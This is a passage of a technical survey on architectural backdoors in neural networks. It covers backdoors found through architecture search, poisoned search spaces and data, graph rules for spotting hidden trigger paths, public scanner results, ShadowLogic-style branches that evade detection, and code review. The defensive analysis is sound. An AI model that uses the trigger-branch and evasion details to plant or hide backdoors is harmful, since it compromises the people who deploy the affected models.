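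The rules for connecting operations probably matter as much as the list of allowed operations. The paper reports that a detector consistently fails if it does not take the original image as input, because retraining changes how the inner layers represent the image, and filters swap places even when the data stay the same. A DARTS cell receives only the outputs of earlier cells, and the first cell receives the output of a convolution with learned filters, so no choice of operations inside a cell can give it direct access to the image.

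Another possible explanation is that DARTS missed a backdoor that the space does contain, because it evaluates its scores after a single approximate training step. The experiment cannot exclude this, so the result is decent evidence that backdoors are hard to find in this space and weaker evidence that there are none.

One kind of backdoor did survive. According to a footnote, its triggers were outside the range of normal data, such as negative pixel values where all real pictures have positive ones. This makes sense because clean pictures never set off such a trigger, so training doesn't correct the model's response to it. A program can easily remove the trigger by limiting every pixel to the permitted range before the picture reaches the model, which takes almost no computation. It has to do this before any rescaling, because many training pipelines shift pixel values so that negative ones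 become normal.

### Why five operations were enough for EVAS

EVAS succeeded in a much smaller search space than the one DARTS uses, so size does not explain the difference. The two attacks use different kinds of trigger. In the DARTS experiment, the attacker fixes one trigger in advance and a model trained on clean pictures has to react to it, so the architecture must contain something that works as a detector whatever the weights are. EVAS needs no detector because its generator is trained against a finished model to produce a separate trigger for each picture. It only needs a model that responds strongly to some small pattern, and any model that can classify pictures has to respond to patterns.

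The kind of trigger also determines what the attacker can achieve. In most classifiers the output layer treats all classes alike, and *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* argues that a backdoor which leaves this layer unchanged cannot target a particular class. In the paper's experiments, changing the layer let the attacker pick any class and succeed every time, even after the model was retrained from scratch. DARTS does not search over the output layer, so a backdoor hidden in one of its cells could at most cause wrong answers, without controlling which class the model predicts. EVAS can target a class because its generator trains against a model whose outputs are already assigned to classes.

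To keep detectors out of a search space, an engineer should therefore fix the input stage and the output layer by hand and let the search fill in only the part between them. Banning suspicious operations is less reliable. The same paper points out that chains of simple, bounded activation functions could act as logic gates. An attacker could build almost any detector from these gates if the search space allowed enough freedom in how operations connect. A ban on exponentials and multiplication would also rule out attention, the central operation in transformers, which uses both.

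The researchers expect richer search spaces to make the attack more practical. They point to randomly wired networks, whose irregular connections could hide a more sophisticated backdoor and perhaps one aimed at a chosen class. The DARTS space seems to protect against the attack, but a space with freer wiring may not.

### The worst architecture on offer

An attacker who only wants the search to produce a bad network may not need a backdoor. The possible damage then depends on the worst architecture in the search space. The first version of *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024) estimates that damage with "anti-search", which makes DARTS search for bad architectures instead of good ones. The researchers trained the architectures from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over five runs.

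| How the architecture was chosen | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DARTS search | 97.20% (±0.14) |
| At random from the DARTS space | 96.88% (±0.25) |
| Anti-search | 93.46% (±0.12) |

A saboteur with full control of the search could more than double the error rate, from 2.8% to 6.5%. That would matter to anyone who had paid for a search, but the network would still be usable for many purposes. The worst possible error rate may be higher than 6.5%, since anti-search relies on the same approximations as DARTS and may not find the worst cell.

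Much of this resilience comes from rules that DARTS applies regardless of the scores. It never keeps the "zero" operation, so it cannot cut the path from input to output, and it gives every middle node two incoming connections. Each cell also has small fixed convolutions at its inputs, so even a cell full of skip connections has weights to train.

The same rules leave ordinary search little to gain. It beat random choice by only 0.32 percentage points, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, while anti-search fell short of random choice by 3.42 points. Stricter rules, such as requiring several convolutions in each cell, could exclude more bad architectures. But every such rule also brings the average architecture closer to the best, and if all the architectures in a space are almost equally good, there is no reason to search it.

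Random choice is therefore a serious alternative for DARTS on CIFAR-10. It takes no search time, and it leaves a saboteur no search to manipulate, provided that the draw is not rigged. Random cells may even be more robust, as they were in the PGD tests by Devaguptapu and colleagues. The case for random choice is weaker in a large and varied search space, where a draw is more likely to produce a bad architecture.

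Requiring high accuracy does not limit how exploitable an architecture can be. Replacing a single convolution in the EVAS cell could make it much harder to attack while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged, so a rule based on accuracy would not distinguish the two cells. Requiring a minimum number of convolutions wouldn't help either, because five of the EVAS cell's six connections are already convolutions.

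### Adding bad operations to the list

An attacker can also tamper with the search space that the engineer controls. Search code often comes from public repositories, and someone who can change the list of operations can influence the result without seeing the user's data. Wu, Saxena and Jain (2021) tested this on ENAS (efficient neural architecture search) in *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*.

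ENAS uses a small recurrent network, called the controller, to choose each layer's operation and the earlier layers it connects to. All candidate networks share one set of weights, so they don't have to be trained separately. The method alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller, which gets a higher reward when the networks it proposes are more accurate on validation data. The controller normally chooses from separable convolutions of two sizes, two pooling operations and the identity, which returns its input unchanged.

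Wu, Saxena and Jain expected a single useless operation to have little effect, because the controller would learn to avoid it. So they added many copies. If the controller starts by choosing at random from the five normal operations and 300 bad ones, it picks a bad one 98% of the time, and it has to learn separately that each copy is useless.

The useless operations included the identity and a dropout layer that randomly sets 90% of values to zero. A follow-up paper, *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search* (Saxena, Wu and Jain, 2021), added a layer of strong random noise. The table gives test error on CIFAR-10, which was 25.3% for the original list of operations.

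| Operation added | 6 copies | 36 copies | 120 copies | 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 27.3% | 40.9% | 55.3% | 69.2% |
| Dropout (90%) | 34.7% | 50.6% | 73.7% | 82.1% |
| Strong noise | 46.7% | 73.8% | 84.4% | 85.5% |

The identity row is the most instructive for a defender because the identity is harmless and was already on the list, yet adding 300 more copies of it raised the error to 69%. The controller could not overcome the imbalance in 300 passes over the data.

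Wu, Saxena and Jain also tested mixtures of bad operations and concluded that they do more damage than copies of a single one. Their evidence is weak. Twenty copies of a group of four operations, 80 in total, gave an error of 65.6%, about what one would expect from the dropout row for 80 copies of dropout alone. Fifty copies of the group did no more damage than twenty.

In the follow-up, Saxena and colleagues used a much smaller attack that added two operations, a dropout layer that erases everything and a 3×3 convolution whose filter points are spread 50 pixels apart. Test error rose from 19.8% to 90.0%. Three hundred copies of the total dropout layer had reached only 84.3%.

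A model that gives the same answer for every CIFAR-10 picture has an error of exactly 90.0%. The most likely cause of this error is a numerical breakdown. Saxena and colleagues chose the dropout layer because it can produce zeros or "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined result. Once such a value gets into the shared weights, it can spread to every candidate that uses them. All the candidates then score the same, so the controller can't learn which are better. If this happened, the two operations broke the search rather than steering it, which makes the attack easier to detect.

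The figures also need careful interpretation because they seem to come from networks that were still using the shared weights. The follow-up's settings leave the option for training a fixed architecture switched off, and an error of 20% to 25% without any attack is far above the 2.76% that DARTS reached after full training. Some of the damage probably comes from weights trained mostly alongside useless operations. Retraining the chosen architecture could undo that part, but it could not fix a network whose only path runs through a layer that erases everything.

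Wu, Saxena and Jain attribute the failure to weight sharing, which makes the controller's estimates of each candidate unreliable. That is plausible, but they did not run a search without shared weights for comparison. DARTS also blends all its operations during the search, so copies would outweigh the useful ones there too. With 300 copies added to its eight operations, each original would start with a share of about 0.3% instead of 12.5%. But when the search ends, DARTS keeps only the operation with the largest share on each connection, and it would take an experiment to find out how often that would be a copy.

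### What an audit of the list can catch

An engineer can find all of these operations before the search starts. Counting the entries exposes 300 copies of the identity operation, although an attacker might disguise them with different names or slightly different settings. Comparing the entries' outputs on the same inputs would catch most of the disguised copies.

Passing random numbers through each operation is enough to find the dropout and noise layers. An operation that always returns zeros, returns an undefined value or gives very different outputs for the same input does not belong on the list of candidate operations. The test takes seconds and needs no data from the user.

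The stretched convolution is harder to notice because it appears as an ordinary 3×3 convolution except for its spacing of 50. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, so when the centre of the filter is on the picture, the other eight points always fall outside it. Its outputs on random numbers would still look normal. The audit therefore has to cover each operation's settings as well as its name. The same is true of dropout, a standard layer that is harmless at moderate rates.

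The attack is easy to notice even without an audit, because no engineer would put a model with an error of 80% or 90% into use. The likely harm is a wasted search, which took between 18 and 36 hours in the follow-up's experiments. Stopping a search as soon as its loss becomes undefined, or when its candidates do no better than chance after several passes, would shorten the wasted time.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose an operation that works well on normal inputs and misbehaves only on a trigger. Random tests would almost never expose such an operation. Suppose the trigger is a 3×3 checkerboard whose light pixels must fall in the brightest tenth of the brightness range and whose dark pixels must fall in the darkest tenth. A random greyscale patch has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching all nine pixels. A 32×32 picture has 900 places for such a patch, so about one random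 picture in a million would set off the operation. Finding the trigger would require reading the code or analysing what the operation computes.

Checking operations one at a time cannot find an exploitable combination, because an honest engineer would approve every operation in the EVAS cell. The program that scores the candidates may also be compromised even if the list of operations is clean. The DARTS search for backdoors and anti-search both kept the same operations and changed only the objective. Altering a few lines of the scoring code can have the same effect as adding hundreds of operations, so that code needs at least as much protection as the list.

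### Poisoned search data

Attackers who can change neither the code nor the list may still be able to tamper with the images. The first version of *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* tested three kinds of tampering on DARTS. One was an attack designed to steer DARTS towards the kind of architecture that anti-search finds, by changing each pixel by up to 16/255 while leaving the labels correct. The other two were random noise of the same strength and random wrong labels.

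After each search, the researchers trained the chosen architecture from scratch on clean images, so any loss of accuracy came from the architecture and not from poisoned weights. Ordinary search had given 97.20% accuracy and random choice 96.88%.

| Kind of tampering | 1% of pictures | 5% of pictures | 10% of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-made, using one model | 97.03% | 97.26% | 97.12% |
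| Purpose-made, using six models | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |
| Random noise | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |

The purpose-made attack did no better than random noise. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, they computed the changes to the pictures against particular sets of weights, and the changes lost their effect on the different weights in the victim's search. Using six models from different stages of training did not solve this. Second, the poisoned pictures pulled in the opposite direction to the clean ones, which outnumbered them by at least nine to one.

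Wrong labels worked better, although they require no computation and no knowledge of the search. With 5% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell one percentage point to 96.20%, below random choice. Doubling the number of wrong labels did not lower accuracy further. The worst cell from these runs had one convolution and otherwise only skip connections, whereas the worst cells from the other attacks had three to five convolutions. The researchers suspect that contradictory labels lead the search to favour skip connections because these are less likely to add to the error.

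If they are right, rules that limit the number of skip connections would also protect the search from bad labels. The study did not include a test of this. A rule requiring at least three convolutions would have rejected the worst cell from the wrong-label runs but accepted the worst cells from the other runs.

The 2024 version of *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* describes DARTS as surprisingly robust. The 2025 version, which covers four search methods, four attacks and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, calls architecture search only "seemingly" robust. Accuracy still falls only slightly, even when the attacker poisons a large share of the data, but these methods add a few percentage points at most, and poisoning can take away much of that gain. For DARTS, the one-point loss is three times what the search had gained over random choice.

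The 2025 version also finds that methods which train their candidates are the least robust, because they depend most on the data. Methods that score candidates without training resist poisoning best, but the architectures they return perform about as well as random ones. Their robustness is therefore of little value, because a search that hardly uses the data cannot learn much from clean data either.

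A search can return improved architectures even when it runs on unrelated data such as MNIST. An engineer could therefore search on a small dataset with carefully checked labels and use the larger, less trustworthy one only for training. Poisoning the larger dataset would then not affect the search. The loss of accuracy probably depends on how different the two tasks are.

This would protect only the choice of architecture. If the same poisoned images go into the final training run, the weights are a better target for an attacker. Pang and colleagues planted backdoors in the weights of most searched networks with almost 100% success, whereas poisoning the DARTS search lowered accuracy by about a point. Poisoning the search makes sense mainly when the victim searches on public data and trains on private data, or downloads an architecture that someone else found on poisoned data.

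These experiments measured accuracy and did not test for backdoors or exploitable cells. Poisoned data seems unlikely to lead DARTS to a built-in checkerboard detector, since even rewriting the objective for that purpose did not produce one. Exploitable cells, however, already exist in ordinary search spaces, so an attacker would only have to make the search select them. The failure of the purpose-made attack suggests that steering the search this precisely is difficult, but that attack was meant to lower accuracy, which the clean pictures counteract. An exploitable cell can also be accurate, so the clean pictures would offer less resistance.

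### When a language model writes the architecture

Engineers can also let a language-model agent write architectures as program code, test them and revise them. The search space then includes anything the programming language can express, so there is no fixed list of operations to audit. The DARTS search for backdoors does not rule them out here, because code can contain exponentials and multiplication and can send the original picture to any layer. The minimum performance that anti-search found does not apply either, since a program can describe a network that does not work at all.

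The control that carries over best is a fixed frame, in which an engineer writes the input stage, the output layer and the training program by hand, and the agent writes only the block in between. If this block receives only the output of the preceding layer, its access to data is as restricted as a DARTS cell's. The restriction has to hold in practice, because code can also reach data by routes other than its official inputs, such as a variable shared with the rest of the program.

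An engineer could also bring back the list of approved operations, letting the agent combine only those and limiting their settings. This would keep out the dropout layers and stretched convolutions that broke ENAS. It would not keep out a detector assembled from approved operations, because an agent can wire them in ways that a DARTS cell does not permit, and the logic gates described in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* need only simple operations. Stricter wiring rules would prevent this, but they would also rule out many of the new designs that are the reason for using an agent.

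Limiting pixel values to their normal range and keeping the scoring program out of the agent's reach both work for any architecture. Comparison with a baseline also works, but the right baseline depends on the search. With DARTS, an engineer can check whether the chosen cell beats a random one. In a search over programs, "a random program" means little, so a well-known hand-designed network of similar size is a better baseline. It can be used to compare exploitability as well as accuracy, as a ResNet-18 can for a downloaded cell.

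Clean search data may matter less when an agent does the search, because the agent draws on what it learned in training and on the papers and code it reads during the task. Those materials take the place of the list of operations used in ordinary search. A published design with a hidden flaw could end up in the agent's code even if nobody had tampered with the user's data or search program, and an audit of the dataset would not find it.

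## Checking the computation graph for hidden paths

A backdoor that recognises a fixed trigger after retraining usually needs its own path from the image to a late part of the network. This path must appear in the computation graph, which records all of a model's operations and how data flows between them, so a defender can look for it without knowing the trigger. Researchers have proposed simple rules for this search, and security companies now scan public models automatically. Graph checks can catch crudely added paths, but they also flag harmless models and cannot find cells like the one from EVAS, which contain no hidden path.

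### Why retraining leaves the checkerboard backdoor in place

The checkerboard backdoor from *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* is an extra branch in an ordinary image classifier. The branch runs the original picture through a fixed detector for neighbouring bright and dark pixels. The detector's output is close to zero for almost every normal picture and very large for one with a checkerboard in the corner. The network adds this output to the features from its convolutions, just before the last few layers turn them into an answer. A large enough output swamps the features, and the model answers wrongly.

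Retraining cannot overwrite the branch, because it has no weights. The layers after it could in principle learn to cancel its effect, but only if the branch is active during training. The researchers found that this can happen when normal pictures trigger a detector too often. Their first version reacted to plain white patches, which occur in many photographs, and did less damage than the checkerboard version.

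They compared the branch with two backdoors stored in the weights of VGG-11, a hand-designed network. BadNets plants its backdoor by poisoning the training data, and Handcrafted by editing the weights after training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for someone who uses the attacker's model unchanged.

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
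| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Checkerboard branch | 80.2% | 10.0% |

For each row, the researchers trained 50 models and picked the one on which the trigger had the largest effect, as an attacker could. 10% accuracy is no better than chance, so the branch does about as much damage as possible. It lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points, which few users would notice.

The differences appear once the user trains the model further. The researchers took models that recognised German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. The Handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass over the data and the BadNets backdoor faded more slowly, but the branch kept working.

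In the last test, the user discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture to recognise 12 celebrities. This removed the two weight backdoors, and the trigger affected those models no more than one that had never had a backdoor. In the model with the branch, the trigger still reduced accuracy to chance. The paper's text describes this as an eightfold fall, although its chart shows about tenfold. One retrained model classified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. The attacker had not chosen that answer, which depended on the weights from the user's own training.

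### Which paths to forbid

The paper suggests three checks but tests none of them. One is to reject every architecture that has a connection from input to output. Taken literally, this would reject every neural network, since the output always depends on the input. The 2022 preprint of *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* states more precisely that a backdoor needs a path from the image to the output without any learnable parameters that could cancel the trigger. This suggests that a program could check for and reject any architecture with a path that bypasses all trainable layers.

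The bypass rule is not sufficient, because the checkerboard backdoor would pass it. In a small example network, two convolutions process the image, a sum combines their result with the output of a fixed detector, and a trainable classifier turns the sum into an answer. A second version connects the detector directly to the answer.

| Path | Trainable layers on the path |
|---|---|
| Image → convolution → convolution → sum → classifier → answer | 3 |
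| Image → detector → sum → classifier → answer | 1 |
| Image → detector → answer | 0 |

The bypass rule rejects only the network whose detector connects directly to the output. In the checkerboard backdoor, the detector feeds into a sum, so its path still runs through the classifier and contains a trainable layer. The published version of the paper accordingly relaxes the preprint's requirement that the detector feed the output directly, and allows an indirect path as long as the detector rarely fires during training. It also drops the preprint's conclusion that simple heuristics can protect users in practice.

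A stricter rule looks at the places where paths meet. For each operation $v$, let $m(v)$ be the smallest number of trainable layers that the image has passed through on any route up to and including $v$:

$$m(v)=t(v)+\min_{u\to v}m(u)$$

Here $t(v)$ is 1 if the operation is trainable and 0 if it is fixed, the minimum is over all operations $u$ that feed into $v$, and $m$ is 0 for the image. The rule rejects any operation that combines an input whose count is 0 with one whose count is higher. In the small network, the second convolution has a count of 2 and the detector has a count of 0, so the rule rejects the sum that combines them. It also rejects the version in which the detector feeds the answer directly. A program can compute all the counts in one pass over the graph.

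This raw-input rule does not flag ordinary skip connections. ResNet and the DARTS networks begin with a convolution, so every later operation has a count of at least 1, however many skip connections follow. For the same reason, the rule adds nothing to a search whose input stage an engineer has fixed by hand. It is more useful for downloaded designs, code written by a language model, or files with an uncertain history.

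Some legitimate designs break both rules. Many networks that remove noise from photographs predict only the noise and subtract it from the original picture, which therefore reaches the output without passing through a trainable layer. A model that plays a game may receive a list of forbidden moves and apply it directly to its final scores. Language models commonly break only the raw-input rule, because they mark the padding at the end of a short text and send that marking to every attention layer. A defender can make exceptions for such designs, but an attacker can hide something in an exempted path, so approving the exact operations on that path is safer than ignoring it.

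The rules also depend on which layers count as trainable. A layer that only rescales each colour channel has learnable weights, but it should not count, because a checkerboard pattern survives the rescaling. In a finished model, the weights are fixed numbers in a file, and a convolution whose weights an attacker set by hand to act as a detector looks just like one trained on data. Retraining from scratch would erase such a detector, so the rules work best together with retraining. They give much less protection to someone who runs a downloaded model without retraining it.

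EVAS networks pass both rules because they start with a convolution, end with an ordinary classifier and contain no extra path for the input image. Stricter versions of the rules would not help.

### Unequal outputs and constant bounds

The paper also suggests checking whether the output layer treats classes unequally, which a backdoor needs it to do to force a chosen class. Swapping two classes of a normal classifier, along with their weights, should leave the graph unchanged. In the targeted variant of the checkerboard backdoor, the branch adds its result to only one class, so swapping that class with another changes the graph.

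This check misses the ordinary checkerboard backdoor, which only causes errors and needs no unusual output layer. A harmless model can also treat some outputs differently from others. An object detector, for example, uses some outputs for objects' positions and others for their names.

The remaining suggestion is to look for components whose outputs always stay within the same constant bounds, using a technique called interval bound propagation. Instead of one picture, the defender sends a range of possible values through the network and works out the range that each operation can produce. If an input lies between $l$ and $u$, multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

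$$[\,wl,\;wu\,]\ \text{if } w\ge 0,\qquad [\,wu,\;wl\,]\ \text{if } w<0$$

and replacing negative values by zero gives $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$.

If a pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1, a trainable layer that multiplies it by 0.5 produces values between 0 and 0.5. If retraining changes the weight to −2, the range becomes −2 to 0. But a fixed detector that subtracts 0.9 from the brightness and replaces negative results with zero has an output between 0 and 0.1, whatever the weights elsewhere. The paper names the technique without describing a procedure, but one way to use it is to repeat the calculation with several random sets of weights and list the components whose bounds never change.

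The list will include harmless components, because fixed steps that resize or rescale the image also have constant bounds. In practice, many sigmoids (functions that squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1) have them too. Deep in a network, the calculated ranges are often so wide that a sigmoid's output range is 0 to 1 with almost any weights. The check is therefore better for drawing up a list to inspect than for rejecting architectures automatically.

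The bounds can also overstate how large a branch's output can be. For example, a detector might multiply the share of bright pixels in a patch by the share of dark ones. Each share can be as high as 1, so interval bound propagation gives a maximum of 1 for the product. But both shares can't be 1 at once, and the true maximum is 1/4, reached when half the pixels are bright and half are dark. This doesn't matter if a defender only wants to know whether the bounds change, but it matters more if they want to know whether the branch is strong enough to overturn the model's answer.

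### What scanners have found

Security companies apply similar ideas on a large scale. Protect AI uses a program called Guardian to scan the models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 1, 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

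Childress and colleagues quote these totals as evidence of architectural backdoors in public models, but the totals cover every kind of threat that Guardian looks for. Many are files that could run a program on the user's computer when loaded, which Guardian flags whether or not the program seems harmful. Protect AI gives no separate count of architectural backdoors. It lists "identified additional architectural backdoors" among its achievements, but in the next sentence it describes extending the detector from ONNX, a common file format for finished models, to other formats such as TensorFlow's, without naming any backdoored model.

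Palo Alto Networks now runs the public database of results and still adds to it. The company's *Understanding Model Threats* describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output, which is close to the bypass rule. It also says that a model with this alert contains a backdoor. The individual results are less definite. According to the company's *Reporting New Threats*, the database grades models as safe, suspicious or unsafe and lets users dispute a finding. The database entry *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* shows that the alert was still in use on July 27, 2026, when the scanner graded an Nvidia model as suspicious. The entry doesn't show a trigger or identify the path.

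At least some alerts are probably false. When a user asked about one in hugging-joe's *security warning on model.onnx*, Minish Lab, which made the model, called it a false positive. They thought the scanner had reacted to the model's unconventional way of computing its output, and pointed to their export code, which contains no suspicious branch. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the exported file could still contain a branch that isn't in the code.

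Childress and colleagues single out SoccerTwos.onnx, a model that plays a simple football game. The file is in *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos-Bad*, a repository belonging to ThomasSimonini, a member of Hugging Face's staff. Hugging Face also marks the ONNX files in giggling-squid's *poca-SoccerTwos* as suspicious, although someone else trained those models. A model for another game, listed as *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* in the Palo Alto Networks database, has the same architectural backdoor alert.

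All three models seem to come from ML-Agents, a toolkit for training game characters. Its export tool may give every file a structure that the scanner flags, which is more likely than several hobbyists independently planting backdoors in small game-playing models. A list of forbidden moves that goes straight to the output would trigger the scanner. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would be easy to check by opening two of the files in a graph viewer and comparing the flagged paths.

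JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* also warns that not every model marked dangerous on Hugging Face is malicious and that some malicious models are not marked. JFrog advertises that its own scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from the scanners on Hugging Face, but its example is an alert about hidden program code, so the figure may not apply to alerts about graphs.

Childress and colleagues describe the scan results inconsistently. They call the flagged files suspicious and acknowledge that no public analysis has shown that the branches respond to a trigger, but elsewhere they describe the same company's findings as the first confirmed examples of such tampering outside the laboratory. The cautious description fits the evidence better. To confirm a backdoor, someone would have to find an input that activates the path and show that it changes the model's answer in a way the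 design does not explain.

Public benchmarks don't fill this gap either. TrojAI is a US government programme that tests detection software on a mixture of clean and tampered models. Childress and colleagues write that its fifteenth round, which they date to 2024, was the first to hide branches in the graph, though a table in their survey rates TrojAI's coverage of structural backdoors as minimal. That round seems to be the one Majurski (2023) announced in *nlp-question-answering-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes its models as question-answering systems poisoned with a trigger and does not mention altered graphs. A high score in that round would therefore be evidence that software can detect weight backdoors, not hidden paths.

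### Branches added to a finished model

The clearest demonstrations of hidden paths come from people who planted them deliberately. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer published *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models*, which describes ShadowLogic, a technique that adds trigger-detecting operations to a finished model's graph without any training or hidden program code. In one demonstration, a ResNet that had correctly recognised photographs of dogs, binoculars and parachutes classified them all as a tench, a kind of fish, when they contained a red square.

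In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested whether such a branch survives fine-tuning. They used a small model that decides whether a camera image contains a person, and a trigger meant to make it answer "no person". For comparison, they trained a conventional backdoor into the weights of the same model.

| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8% | 36.2% |
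| With added branch | 76.8% | 100% |
| With added branch, fine-tuned | 77.4% | 100% |
| With backdoor in the weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| With backdoor in the weights, fine-tuned | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning appears to have removed the weight backdoor completely, although Ring and Divyanshu say only that it more than halved the backdoor's success. After fine-tuning, the model gave the attacker's answer 35.7% of the time, about as often as the original model did simply by making mistakes (36.2%, first row). Fine-tuning had no effect on the branch.

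Childress and colleagues write that ShadowLogic survives a full retraining on ImageNet, but the experiment did not include retraining from scratch. The branch would remain if the user reset the weights in the tampered file and retrained that model, but not if the user rebuilt the model from the original source code, because the attacker never added the branch there.

The bypass rule catches both image-classification examples, because the branch reads the image and changes the answer without passing through a trainable layer. Both the bypass rule and the raw-input rule miss another of HiddenLayer's demonstrations, in which an object detector stops reporting people whenever it detects a person and a cup in the same scene. The added logic reads the model's own detections, which have already passed through all the trainable layers. This logic would survive retraining, unlike a trigger detector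 that reads the network's inner layers, because the "person" output still has to mean person afterwards. An engineer can deal with this by allowing only a short list of known operations after the last trainable layer. The output symmetry check would also help, because the added logic treats people differently from everything else.

HiddenLayer's scanner detected the branch in the camera model, but this was a weak test because the company had built the backdoor and knew what to look for. *ShadowLogic*, a later paper on language models, describes an attack designed to evade detection. It reports that an attacker can make the added operations resemble standard parts of a model. A scanner that searches for unusual operations will therefore miss some branches that a check of the whole path might find.

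### Removing a suspicious branch

The obvious response to a suspicious branch is to remove it. In the small network above, this means deleting the detector and its connection to the sum, which leaves the original network. Clean accuracy should hardly change, because the detector contributed almost nothing on normal pictures.

A defender can test a branch before deciding what it is for by setting its output to zero, which shows how much the model depends on it. If accuracy on clean data falls a lot, the branch is useful and needs closer study. If accuracy stays the same, the user loses little by removing the branch, whether or not anyone meant harm. The test data should include unusual cases, since a branch that handles padding, for example, would seem useless if none of the test texts were padded.

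Childress and colleagues say that *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* reports an experiment in which removing the checkerboard branch cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 2%. Neither the published paper nor the preprint contains this experiment. The 2% figure also looks too low, because the attack succeeds whenever the model gives a wrong answer, and the VGG-11 with no backdoor already misclassified 22% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that had a checkerboard on them. Removing the branch should bring the error rate back to roughly that level.

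Removal is probably still effective when the branch is separate from the rest of the network. It is harder when an attacker has spread the trigger logic over several layers or made it share operations with the normal path. Childress and colleagues advise removing one branch at a time and measuring the attack's success rate after each removal, since a rate that stays at around 40% would suggest another branch. Measuring it requires knowing the trigger, which a defender can often work out from what the removed branch computes.

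A defender could instead train the model to ignore the trigger by adding it to training pictures with their correct labels, so that the layers after the branch learn to cancel it. This is a weaker defence, and it can't work if the branch overwrites the answer after the last trainable layer, because no later layer can learn to correct it. A filter that looks for small, unusually influential patches in each picture might stop the checkerboard trigger. The researchers who built the backdoor expect it would, but they point out that an attacker could design a trigger that covers the whole image.

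### When the file differs from the design

Checking a model's source code is not enough, because users often run an exported or compiled version instead. A developer usually writes and trains a model in a framework such as PyTorch, exports it to a format such as ONNX, and may then compile it for a particular chip. Without changing the source code, a compromised tool can add a branch at any of these steps, and anyone with access to the exported file can edit it afterwards.

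Childress and colleagues recommend keeping a reference copy of the intended architecture and comparing the exported graph with it. An exact comparison would raise constant false alarms, because honest export tools also rewrite graphs. For instance, a network may multiply a value by 2 in one layer, then multiply the result by 3 and add 1 in the next. The export tool can replace both layers by a single one that computes

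$$3(2x)+1=6x+1$$

The graph now has one operation instead of two but gives the same results. A useful comparison program first applies all such known simplifications to both graphs, then matches the remaining operations and connections and lists any without a match. For the small network with a detector, the list would contain the detector and its connections to the image and the sum.

This method needs no rule about which paths are suspicious, so it can find an added branch even if the branch uses common operations and starts late in the network. It is therefore a better defence against ShadowLogic than a general scanner if the user has a trustworthy reference, but people who download a finished model often don't. Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary test images cannot replace this method, because a dormant branch would leave those outputs unchanged.

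A reproducible build removes some of the dependence on a single computer. The developer publishes the source code, the trained weights and the exact versions of all the tools, and ensures that the export always produces an identical file. Other people then repeat the export and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the file does. If an attacker has tampered with the export tool on the developer's computer, the hashes will differ. Repeating the training exactly is much harder, because small differences in the order of calculations lead to different weights, but the export check can start from the trained weights.

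Matching hashes are reassuring only if the people who produced them used clean tools. If the attacker compromised the official release of the export tool, everyone who used it would get the same tampered file. Exporting with an independently written tool could expose the tampering. The two tools would produce different files even without tampering, so the defender would have to go back to comparing their graphs.

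Model signing lets users detect changes made to a model file after the build. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature also shows that the file came from someone who holds the secret key, which a model's name does not. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* describes how attackers can exploit trust in a Hugging Face name by registering it after its previous owner has given it up and publishing a different model under it.

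The signature has to cover everything the user will run, including the graph, the weights and any accompanying code. If the developer signs only the source code and a compromised tool adds a branch during export, the exported file has no valid signature of its own. Signing after the export would make the tampered file pass the signature check.

A signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not make the design safe. A developer could copy a public architecture without noticing its hidden branch, train it on clean data, export it with uncompromised tools and sign the file in good faith. Other people could reproduce the file exactly, and its graph would match the source code, but the branch would still be there because it was part of the design from the start.

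## Review of architecture code by people and language models

Even a correctly signed design can be unsafe, so someone still has to review it. In two small studies, most developers who read backdoored architecture code missed the backdoor, even after a warning. In tests, language models now catch most flaws planted in ordinary software, but those tests did not use architecture code. An exploitable cell made of ordinary operations is even harder to catch, because no line of its code is wrong.

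### Eleven developers and six backdoored networks

The checkerboard backdoor responds to only one kind of pattern. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), Langford, Shumailov and colleagues extended the idea to any trigger, with detectors that typically take about nine lines of code. If a detector never reacts to normal pictures, it doesn't affect training, so the backdoored network ends up with exactly the same weights as a clean one trained from the same random seed. Accuracy tests can't reveal such a backdoor, so the researchers checked whether people would notice the code.

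The researchers recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department, including five undergraduates and five PhD candidates. Each person first compared five pairs of networks in a code editor and said which network in each pair they preferred and why. They had one minute to read each network. The researchers did not mention backdoors until the second part, when they explained what an architectural backdoor does. Participants then had two minutes per network to point out anything suspicious.

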